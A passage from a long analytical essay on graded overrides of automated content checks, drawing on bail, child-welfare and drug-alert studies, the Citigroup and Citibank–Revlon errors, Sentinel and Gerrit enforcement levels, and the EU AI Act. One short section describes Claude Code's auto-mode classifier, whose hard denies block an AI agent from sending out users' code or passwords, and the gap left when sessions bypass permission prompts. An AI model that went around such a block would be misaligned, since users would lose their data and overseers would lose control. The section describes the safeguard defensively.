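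It is difficult to measure whether the judges were right, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. A shop that tries to learn from its blocked pages has the same problem, since customers can't complain about pages that never went live. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the judges' rota, which assigned cases more or less at random within a shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody, so the researchers could use those results to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that strictness alone didn't count for or against a judge.

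They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than a random choice at the same release rate, though the standard error is 14 points, so the share could be much lower or higher. In the break-even rule, those judges had a second factor below 1. A reviewer like that in the shop would break even below 2.7, and the shop would do better by choosing at random.

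The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck doesn't explain most of their advantage. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. So a few people can improve on an automated recommendation by overruling it, and their past records help to identify them.

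Some of this shouldn't carry over to product pages, because a judge predicts what a stranger will do next month, while a reviewer mostly judges whether a sentence is true now and can often look it up. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) draw this distinction in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They write that people can be expected to notice when software has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at foreseeing which children are at risk.

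Experiments on people working with AI support the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The systems tested are now old and the average may well have changed, but it still seems sensible to ask whether the reviewer outperforms the automated check. A reviewer who is worse than the check at spotting a particular fault should not overrule it on that fault.

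### Screeners who saw faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues' own study is the most encouraging of the group, and a software fault made it possible. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It marked calls above a certain score as "mandatory" investigations, which screeners could drop only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. The researchers later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown.

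Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory mark and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode false alarms more often than real ones, even though an override had to go through a supervisor. But the difference wasn't large, and they still followed more than half of the mistaken marks.

Screeners did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated calls whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

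For the shop, a score that is too low resembles a bad field that the gate has passed. The study's strongest result therefore supports having people read what the gate passes more than it supports letting them release what the gate has stopped. The study also looks back at old records with no control group, and the "right" score is only the tool's own estimate of risk.

Screeners don't always adjust when a tool goes wrong. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes immigration officers whose risk tool stopped recommending release. It recommended detention much more often after June 2017, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule an officer who chose release. Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides can evidently block good ones too.

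### Doctors who overrode drug alerts

Drug alerts are the closest match to a flagged field, because an expert can go back to the patient's record and judge whether each override was right. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues review, doctors overrode 46–96% of alerts, and experts judged 29–100% of those overrides appropriate. The type of alert accounts for part of the variation. The share judged appropriate was 63–100% for drug allergies, 14–57% for alerts about older patients, and 0–95% for interactions between two drugs.

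Even the pattern by type doesn't hold everywhere. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, and that allergy alerts were the ones they most often overrode wrongly. A company probably can't rely on another company's figures to decide which checks are safe to override.

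Two of the studies give enough detail to apply the break-even rule. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covers 382 alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A panel of a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse judged from the records whether each alert mattered for the patient and whether the doctor who received it had responded properly. Doctors had overridden 355 of the alerts, and the panel considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified, which is on its face an excellent record.

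But only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, and doctors overrode 15 of those, slightly more than half. Their record looks excellent because almost every alert was a false alarm. Somebody who overrode every alert without reading it would also have been right about 93% of the time. The first factor in the rule, which describes the gate, is about 12 here, and the second, which describes the doctors, is about 1.8.

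Park and colleagues picked alerts that doctors often overrode, so the sample makes the software look worse than it was overall. The panel members also agreed only moderately about the alerts and even less about the doctors' responses, and 28 relevant alerts is a small denominator. Still, it seems right to warn that a high share of justified overrides may reveal very little about the reviewer.

The other study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), examined a better check. It covered drug-interaction alerts in 36 American primary-care practices, where a committee had spent years removing unhelpful rules. The alerts warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury, but doctors and other prescribers still overrode 60% of them. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate.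 The other 158 had left patients at greater risk of dangerously low blood pressure, heart trouble and similar harms.

To override one of these alerts, a doctor had to choose a reason from a list. The most common was "will monitor as recommended". Doctors gave that reason in 121 of the appropriate overrides, and the records show that the monitoring happened in 43. The appropriate overrides were acceptable on condition that the doctor followed up, and across all reasons, doctors did what was needed in 214 of 338 cases. A shop that lets a reviewer release a page with a note like "will confirm noise level with supplier" should expect that some reviewers won't do what they wrote.

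Placed beside the hypothetical shop, the two studies sit at opposite ends:

| Who decides | Rightly released | Wrongly released | Overrides pay if $L/W$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop reviewer, sensitivity 0.6 | 466 | 72 | 6.5 |
| Shop reviewer, sensitivity 0.136 | 466 | 156 | 3.0 |
| Coin toss in the shop | 245 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Doctors in Park and colleagues | 340 | 15 | 23 |
| Doctors in Slight and colleagues | 338 | 158 | 2.1 |

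The last two rows treat a justified override as a good field freed and an unjustified one as a bad field released, which is a rough but useful approximation. A ratio of 2.1 is alarming for alerts about serious injury, because it would mean that missing a real interaction may be no more than about twice as bad as changing a prescription needlessly. Slight and colleagues chose the doctors who overrode the most alerts, so the typical doctor in those practices may have done better.

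### What good overriders have that bad ones lack

The bail study is the only one here that directly compares good and bad overriders, and most of the obvious explanations don't account for the difference. The better judges didn't override less often or have more years of experience, and they didn't differ noticeably in sex, race or party. Judges with a past career in the police were less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the information in the algorithm in nearly the same way.

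The better and worse judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a defendant's address or signs of mental illness. Those facts made the better judges more accurate and the worse ones less accurate. The worse judges were more inclined to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasized mental health, drug use and money. After an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a violent crime, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A reviewer at the shop would be reacting in the same way if they blocked every heater for a week after reading about a house fire. The second premise therefore needs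 qualifying, because extra information helps only people who can tell which of it matters.

Time probably matters, although the evidence is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners succeeded because they had access to the original records, time to inspect them, and earlier training in making the decision without a score. The researchers based this view on conversations with staff because they couldn't vary any of these conditions. Bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. Haste may help explain why judges did badly as a group, but not why some did well, since they all worked under the same conditions.

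Feedback is a plausible third ingredient, but it has the least support. The managers in the hiring study were mostly recruiters who didn't run the daily work, so they may seldom have seen how their exceptions turned out. If judges rarely learn the results of their decisions, that would also explain why they learned so little from years of experience. No study here gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so this remains a guess.

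Outside pressure doesn't seem to have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed the advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Telling reviewers that management is watching their overrides may reduce the number of overrides without improving their quality.

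A shop that wants to know which reviewers should be allowed to override a check has to look at their results. It can take a hundred fields where a reviewer overrode the check and compare them thoroughly with the data sheet, the price list and the law. If the reviewer's sensitivity is 0.6, about 13 of the hundred would be bad, and if it is 0.136, about 25 would be. Chance will blur that difference somewhat, but a hundred fields are enough to identify the worst reviewers. The comparison is fair only if the reviewers handle findings from the same checks. Otherwise the reviewer working with the least accurate check will score best, as happened with the doctors in Seoul.

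### A medical term and a missing warning

The break-even ratio of 6.5 is an average over every check in the shop, so it is a poor guide to any single check. Suppose the 670 flagged fields come from two checks. One bans the names of diseases, because the lawyers don't want a page to claim that a product treats anything. It has stopped 450 good fields and 60 bad ones. The other stops any electrical product without a safety warning, and it has stopped 40 good fields and 120 bad ones. The reviewer's rates are the same for both.

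| Check | Good fields freed | Bad fields released | Overrides pay if $L/W$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned disease names | 428 | 24 | 18 |
| Missing safety warning | 38 | 48 | 0.8 |

A blood pressure monitor fails the disease check because its description reads "suitable for people with diagnosed hypertension". The manufacturer's data sheet, which the reviewer has open, gives that as the intended use. The reviewer should be able to release the page, because all four premises look sound: the finding is a false alarm, the reviewer has evidence that the check doesn't use, the shop can withdraw the page within minutes if the lawyers object, and rewording would do harm, since "suitable for people with a certain condition" wouldn't help buyers.

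On the next page in the queue, a herbal tea "helps control hypertension". This is the kind of claim the lawyers had in mind, but a reviewer who has just released thirty false alarms may release it too. If a complaint from the regulator costs the shop fifty times as much as a wrong block, a break-even ratio of 18 is too low to justify overrides. The shop could then show the data sheet's statement of intended use beside each finding. If that raised the reviewer's sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9, the ratio would rise to about 71, which is high enough to justify overrides. Whether this check should have an override therefore depends partly on what other information the reviewer sees.

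A fan heater with an empty warning field is different. The check only tests whether the field contains text, so it is almost never wrong about that. Its 40 false alarms are products that don't need a warning, such as a heater's carrying case filed under "heaters". The reviewer can correct the category of those products so that the check no longer applies. For a real heater, the reviewer can copy the warning from the manufacturer's manual. Either fix takes a few minutes, while a wrong release could lead to a fire.

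A more skilled reviewer wouldn't justify allowing an override here. Even at a sensitivity of 0.9, the override would be worthwhile only if a missing warning were less than about 3.2 times as bad as losing those few minutes. Making this check a hard block, which the reviewer can't override, would prevent 48 of the 72 bad releases in the whole batch and give up only 38 of the 466 good ones. The block is harder to justify when a heater's manufacturer supplies no warning and takes a week to answer emails. It then costs a week of sales, but the reviewer still has no evidence that the heater is safe to sell without a warning.

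## Which checks a reviewer may override, and on whose authority

A shop uses two grades of enforcement if it blocks pages that lack a safety warning, with no override, but lets reviewers release pages that contain banned disease names. It can choose from at least three others: showing a warning but publishing the page anyway, requiring a second person to agree to an override, or letting a named person release a page in an emergency and having a colleague review the decision afterwards.

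Two tools for software teams already offer most of these grades. HashiCorp's Sentinel, described in *Enforcement Levels*, tests planned changes to a company's servers and networks against written policies. The other is Gerrit, an open-source tool that programmers use to review each other's code before merging it, which is covered in *Submit Requirements*.

| Grade | What a failed check does | In Sentinel | In Gerrit |
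|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Shows or logs the finding and lets the content out | "Advisory" | A vote that no requirement depends on |
| Soft block | Stops the content until the reviewer overrides | "Soft mandatory" | A requirement with an override condition |
| Soft block with a second approver | Stops the content until another person agrees | "Soft mandatory", if only other people have permission to override | An override condition that needs another person's vote |
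| Hard block | Stops the content until it passes or somebody changes the check | "Hard mandatory" | A requirement with no override condition |
| Emergency override with later review | Lets a named person release the content at once, and a colleague reviews it later | No level of its own | An override condition for emergencies (the team has to arrange the review) |

Someone writes a Sentinel policy, such as a rule that deployments happen only in business hours, and the operator picks its grade when installing it. The same policy can therefore be advisory in one place and hard mandatory in another. This would suit the shop's phrase check, which is right far more often about descriptions than about safety warnings.

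Whether a reviewer can override a check also depends on the reviewer's permissions. In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, only users with the "manage policy overrides" permission can release a run that fails a soft-mandatory policy, according to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*. For everyone else, the policy is a hard block. Each override covers only one run.

The only way to get past a hard-mandatory policy is to remove it. Whoever can do that has more power than a reviewer who can override a check, because removing the policy lets through everything it would have blocked. The shop's lawyers used this power when they deleted "safe to leave" from the word list at 8 a.m.

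The name of an enforcement level can also be misleading, so the surest way to test a hard block is to try to override it. When HCP Terraform runs Sentinel policies as "policy evaluations", it converts both soft mandatory and hard mandatory to a level called "mandatory", which users can override. For another kind of policy on the same service, "mandatory" means that nobody can override it. Florian's forum post *Hard-mandatory policies can be overridden* describes a newcomer who set a policy to hard mandatory and could still override it, probably because of this conversion.

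Gerrit requirements have separate conditions for when they apply, when a change satisfies them, and when somebody has overridden them. In the shop, the warning check would apply to electrical products, pass if the warning field contains text, and be overridden if the product safety manager votes for release. Gerrit records the status "OVERRIDDEN" whenever the override condition is true, even if the change also passes, so a count of those records overstates how many failures people have released. A separate status, "FORCED", marks changes that somebody merged directly without review. By default, a subproject's team can't redefine a requirement that the parent project has set.

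### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

One trading error in 2022 ran into nearly every grade in the table within 15 minutes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined Citigroup's London securities firm a total of £61.6 million. The account below comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

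The trader checked the value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a pop-up showed 711 warnings in a single list, with 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. A soft block on baskets above $100 million was at the bottom of the list. It should have given the basket's value, but market data was missing, so it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

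The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box then showed the remaining 291 orders and their total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system rejected seven more orders and began selling the other $189 billion in small slices, which it would have spread over the day. While it sold, automatic controls suspended 242 orders.

At 09:07 the trader opened a different system, which showed the firm's exposure to the market. The exposure should have been about $1.1 billion positive, but it was $800 million negative and growing. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A European share index had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes of the selling, and the firm lost $48 million.

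| Control | Grade | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Notices about 284 incoming orders above $25m each | Warning only | Nobody acted on them |
| Limits of $100m per basket, and of $50m or 30% of a usual day's volume per order | Soft block | The trader overrode them all with one click |
| Suspensions while the orders were trading | Soft block with a second approver | Held 242 orders worth $163bn |
| Limits of $2bn and 200m shares per order | Hard block | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248bn |
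| Limit of $4bn per basket | Hard block, on the New York desk only | Would have cancelled the whole basket |

The suspensions count as a soft block with a second approver because only a monitoring desk, not the trader, could lift them. The desk's usual staff were on leave, and the colleagues covering for them were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the newswires for a cause. They didn't act on any of the alerts, so the orders behind the 284 notices went ahead, while those behind the 242 suspensions stayed stopped. If the second person may be absent or distracted, the software should hold the content until that person agrees, because content that is published unless they object could go out without review.

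The hard limits stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they checked each order separately. The basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, under the $2 billion limit. After the incident the firm cut that limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just below the new limit would still add up to $87 billion. A limit on the total would have caught the mistake however the basket was divided. The New York desk had used one since May 2013, and the London desk got one eleven days after the incident.

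The shop's checks have the same gap. One heater priced 20% too low raises no suspicion. If every price in the catalogue dropped by 20% overnight, something would obviously be wrong, but no check on a single page can detect that.

The soft limit on the basket also couldn't calculate the value it was meant to test, yet it still appeared as one more warning to override. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that in Sentinel, by contrast, a policy that breaks before reaching a verdict, for instance because of a syntax error, gets the status "Errored", and nobody can override it even if it is only soft mandatory. This seems right to me as a default for a shop too, because a reviewer can't reasonably disagree with a check that reached no verdict. However, a dead data feed could then hold up every page until somebody repairs it.

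The firm had some warning of these weaknesses. In August 2020 its auditors reported that nobody in the region monitored whether overrides of soft limits in this order system were appropriate. In another of the firm's systems, according to the PRA, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months, and raised it 31 times, without the approval that the firm's own rules required, because they didn't know they needed it. If reviewers can edit the threshold of a hard block, it is effectively a soft block, because they can get past it by changing the threshold.

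### What a nearly hard stop cost in two hospitals

A hard limit on the basket would have had almost no downside for Citigroup, because no trader urgently needs to sell $444 billion of shares, the amount entered by accident. Doctors, however, sometimes need to prescribe two drugs that normally shouldn't be taken together.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they ran with colleagues at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and published in 2010. The trial tested ways to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Half of the nearly 2,000 clinicians got a pop-up that blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already on the other. The other half got a warning call from a pharmacist,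 which was the existing practice.

Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the pop-up a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it in ways that were deliberately inconvenient. They could phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave the pneumonia reason only seven times.

Clinicians who saw the pop-up didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. The ten-minute window may somewhat overstate the pop-up's effect, since a pharmacist's call could come later. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

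But the pop-up also delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered it. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no specific injury from the delays, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the pop-up from the other group was ethical.

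The message's wording may have contributed to the warfarin delays, though Strom and Schinnar don't make that link. The message told clinicians whom to call if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but it told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and gave no way to order both drugs for a patient who needed them at once.

They also say that the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm, because that would require checking how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. In terms of the break-even rule, the trial measured some wrong blocks but not the harm from wrong releases. The hospitals kept using the pharmacist's call, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes with good reason.

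On most product pages, a wrong block means some lost sales, so a hard block is much easier to justify there than in a hospital. Still, given what happened in the trial, every hard block should have a way to override it in urgent cases, and the message the reviewer sees should explain it.

### A block that approval cannot lift

Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's AI model writes and runs code on a user's computer, has a recent version of the hard block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to. Most of the classifier's blocks are soft, because the model usually responds by finding a safer way or asking the user for approval.

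Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, whatever the user says. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own rules, which apply even when people in their organisation ask for an exception.

This protects against a reflexive "yes", because leaving the mode is a separate and deliberate step. It protects less when someone has already left the mode, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The shop would have a similar gap if a reviewer who can't release a page on the review screen could still paste it into the publishing system.

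### When a second approver helps

In the hypothetical batch of 10,000 fields, reviewers release 466 good fields and 72 bad ones that the gate had stopped. Suppose a second person must agree to each of these 538 overrides. If that person approves a share $c$ of the 72 bad overrides, $72c$ bad fields are still released.

| Second approver | $c$ | Bad fields released | Extra readings per bad field stopped |
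|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the first, with independent errors | 0.4 | 29 | 12 |
| Shares most of the first reviewer's mistakes | 0.9 | 65 | 75 |
| Shares all of them | 1 | 72 | None stopped |

The second approver would also wrongly block about 23 good fields. Each person may read less carefully because the other will read too. If each catches only 40% of bad fields instead of 60%, together they release about 65 bad fields even when their errors are independent, only slightly fewer than one careful reviewer would.

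The value of $c$ depends mostly on what the second person looks at. A colleague who checked the same field on the Citigroup trader's screen would have seen −58,000,000 and might well have agreed. The trader found the error alone, by opening a system that calculated the position differently. Three people failed to stop Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020 because they all had the same wrong belief about a setting.

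Software can easily ensure that two approvals come from different people. Gerrit can require a vote from someone who didn't upload the change, or who neither wrote nor uploaded it, and can require different voters for different kinds of approval. But software can't check whether those people know different things. To check a price, the shop could ask someone in the pricing team to type in the correct figure from the price list without seeing the page. The software would then compare that figure with the one on the page, so a shared assumption about what heaters cost couldn't let a wrong price through.

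Second approvals also take time. If a lawyer had to agree to every override of the disease-name check, the legal team would get 452 requests from this batch, 428 of them about good fields. With that many requests, lawyers would probably start agreeing by habit. A second approver makes more sense for a check that produces few overrides and guards against serious harm.

### Overrides for emergencies

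Suppose the fan heater's manufacturer recalls it at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The shop has to publish the recall notice word for word, including the sentence "This heater is not safe to leave plugged in". The phrase check blocks the notice, and the lawyers who could agree to an override have gone home. Normally a blocked page can stay offline until Monday, but delaying this one is dangerous because customers are still using a heater that might catch fire.

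An emergency override lets the manager on duty publish the notice immediately. It should cover only that text on that page, and lapse on Monday unless the lawyers confirm it. Someone other than the manager should review the decision later and have the power to reverse it. If the shop uses emergency overrides every week, the check probably needs repair or a different grade.

One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended orders in a stock after its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed this emergency change until after the incident two years later. During the incident, the control suspended eight orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%, and the firm restored that threshold four days later. Raising the threshold in 2020 was perhaps reasonable, but it loosened the control for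 every later order too, whereas overriding the control for single orders would have affected only those orders.

### What the law adds

A company can't give its reviewers authority that the law withholds. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act attach legal consequences to human review, and both are easy to misread as granting a right to override checks.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and policing. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. For a page generator, the equivalent would be the power to reject a page. Article 14 doesn't require that a reviewer be able to publish what a separate safety check has stopped. But if the check is itself a high-risk system, such as an AI that screens out job applicants, a hard block that no overseer could lift would seem to conflict with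 the article.

The same article also requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification addresses the problem of shared mistakes, at least in principle. None of this applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

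Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to disclose when AI wrote text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a named person takes responsibility for it. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* notes that ordinary marketing copy typically falls outside this rule, so the heater page probably needs no label, whether or not someone reviews it.

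An article on the shop's website about preventing house fires could fall under it, though. Under the flagged-items rule, the article could be published unread and would then need a label. An accidental click on "Approve" would be a weak reason to leave the label off. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, finds that the outcome under the European Commission's guidelines often depends on whether somebody exercised real control. The guidelines, published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November 2026, also confirm that labelling a deepfake doesn't make misleading advertising lawful.

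The European Commission published the final code of practice on labelling on 10 June 2026. The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary. One of the code's four commitments for organisations that use AI covers human review and editorial control. On 8 July the Commission judged the code adequate for showing compliance, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* points out that signing it isn't conclusive proof. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the same source.

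### Grades for the shop's checks

The grades below assume that the reviewer has the manufacturer's data sheet open but can't see the price list. Where the table shows a hard block, somebody can still fix the content or the record behind it, and the page then passes normally.

| Check | Grade | Who can act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title over 80 characters | Warning only | The reviewer, if the title displays badly | A long title does little harm, and the reviewer can see it |
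| Claim without support, such as "quiet" | Soft block | The reviewer | An AI judge makes this check and may often be wrong; the reviewer can look the claim up |
| Banned disease name | Soft block, with the intended use shown beside the finding | The reviewer | Most findings are false alarms, and the data sheet settles them |
| "Safe to leave" in a safety warning | Soft block with a second approver | The reviewer and a product safety specialist who has the manual | The phrase usually follows "not", but a real error could start a fire |
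| "Safe to leave" in any other field | Hard block | The reviewer rewords it | The phrase is rarely right there, and rewording takes a minute |
| Missing warning on an electrical product | Hard block | The reviewer copies the warning from the manual or corrects the category | The check is almost never wrong about an empty field |
| Price differs from the price list | Hard block | The pricing team corrects the page or the list | The reviewer has no evidence against the list |
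| Many prices in one batch changed sharply | Hard block on the whole batch | The head of pricing can raise the limit for one night, for a planned sale | Each price may look believable alone |
| Public-interest article with neither a label nor a recorded review | Hard block | A named editor reads it, or the shop adds the label | The law requires one or the other |
| Any gate that could not run | Hard block until it runs | Technical staff repair it | Nobody knows what an override would release |
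| Recall notice stopped by the phrase check | Emergency override with later review | The manager on duty, then the lawyers on the next working day | Delay could injure customers |

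## Overrides that apply to the wrong field or item

Even when a reviewer has permission to override a check and judges the text correctly, the override can cause the software to release different text. The reviewer judges one problem in one piece of text, but the software has to apply that judgement to a particular field, item and check, and it can get any of them wrong.

Suppose automated checks have stopped two fields on the product page for an electric blanket. The disease-name check stopped the description because it says the blanket is "not suitable for people with diabetes". The manufacturer's manual says the same thing, so this finding is a false alarm. A check that compares warnings with manuals correctly stopped the safety warning, which says customers can leave the blanket on all night, although the manual says to switch it off before going to sleep.

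The reviewer opens the finding on the description, looks it up in the manual and rightly clicks "Approve". If the software stores the click as an override for the whole page, it lifts both blocks, and the dangerous warning goes out without the reviewer having read it.

An override can miss its target in at least four other ways:

| Where the override goes wrong | What the reviewer judged | What the software releases |
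|---|---|---|
| Whole item instead of one field | The blanket's description | The description and the dangerous warning |
| Wrong field | A massage cushion's short description, which tells people with heart disease to ask a doctor | The long description, which claims the cushion "prevents heart disease" |
| Wrong item | "Switches itself off after two hours", on a heater with a timer | The same sentence on a heater of the same name without a timer |
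| Wrong check | "Quiet", in an air purifier's description, which the data sheet supports | "Relieves asthma", in the same description, which a different check had stopped |
| Only some of the fields needed | A new description that calls a heater "suitable for bathrooms" | That description, without the new warning to mount the heater well away from the bath |

Most of these errors happen because the software stores too little detail about the override. If it stores only the word "description", it can pick the wrong one of two fields and publish the cushion's long description. If it stores the product's name instead of its record number, it mixes up the two heaters. A tool that accepts one decision per product, as Optimizely's does, makes it easy to release a whole item by accident.

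The bathroom heater case is different because the software does exactly what the reviewer asked. The description and the warning were both awaiting review, and the reviewer released only the description. If the shop publishes each field separately, the page now advertises the heater for bathroom use but still shows last year's warning, which doesn't mention the bath.

These errors are hard to find afterwards because the log shows an authorised reviewer, a permitted override and a good reason, and the reviewer will confirm all three if asked.

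### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

The costliest known example of setting only some of the fields happened at Citibank, which administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. A federal court in New York described what happened next in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

On 11 August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of another one, and Revlon agreed to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, couldn't easily pay the interest alone. As the law firm Cadwalader explains, the easiest method was to enter the transaction as a full repayment of the loan, which would trigger the interest payments, and to divert the principal to an internal account. Staff therefore relied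 on an override to keep the principal from going to the lenders.

The override was necessary because Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank by default. To keep the $894 million of principal inside, staff had to set the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields to the internal account. The person who entered the payment set only PRINCIPAL.

Citibank required three people to agree to such a payment. A "maker" entered it, a "checker" verified it, and an "approver" did a final check of both their work. All three believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough. The screen, which the law firm Lowenstein reproduces, would have reassured them, because it showed the principal going to an internal ledger and an instruction to overwrite the default. The purpose of the two empty fields was not obvious from their names.

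The user then saw a final warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt asking whether to continue. The warning looked correct because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. It gave no amount, so it would have looked the same for $7.8 million as for $900 million. Flexcube then sent the lenders Citibank's own money, in the exact amount Revlon owed them.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others, who had received more than $500 million, refused. The district court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the money, but the Second Circuit vacated that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

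The checker and the approver could have caught a mistyped account number, but not a mistaken belief they shared with the maker. A fourth person with the same training would probably have agreed too.

Banking Dive quotes the judge as writing that the procedure had obviously failed here, but that because the mistake was unprecedented, the procedure seemed to have generally been successful. That is a fair defence of having three people check ordinary payments, but a weaker one for this unusual workaround, since a long record of correct ordinary payments doesn't show that anyone understood the FRONT and FUND fields.

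Any of the three could have noticed the mistake if the screen had shown what the settings would do instead of the settings themselves. Someone who didn't know Flexcube would understand a line reading "About $900 million will leave the bank." For the bathroom heater, the equivalent is a preview of the page as customers will see it after the override, with the old warning under the new description.

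Citibank's override was meant to hold something back, so whatever an incomplete override failed to cover went out. In the shop, a reviewer's override releases something, so an incomplete one is much less dangerous if the software is strict about what each override covers. The missed field stays blocked, which usually causes a delay.

### Matching decisions by position or by identifier

The software also has to connect each decision with its field. When a reviewer handles several fields at once, the simplest method is to keep the fields and decisions in two lists in the same order and match them by position, so that the third decision applies to the third field. This works only as long as neither list changes.

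In the example below, the disease-name check has stopped five descriptions. The reviewer decides on all five, but before the decisions take effect, the supplier withdraws the blood pressure monitor and its description drops off the list.

| Place | Product and claim | Reviewer's decision | What the software does after the monitor drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blood pressure monitor, "for people with hypertension" | Release | Nothing, because the item has gone |
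| 2 | Knee support, "for people with arthritis" | Release | Releases it, using decision 1 |
| 3 | Herbal tea, "helps control hypertension" | Hold | Releases it, using decision 2 |
| 4 | Glucose meter, "for people with diabetes" | Release | Holds it, using decision 3 |
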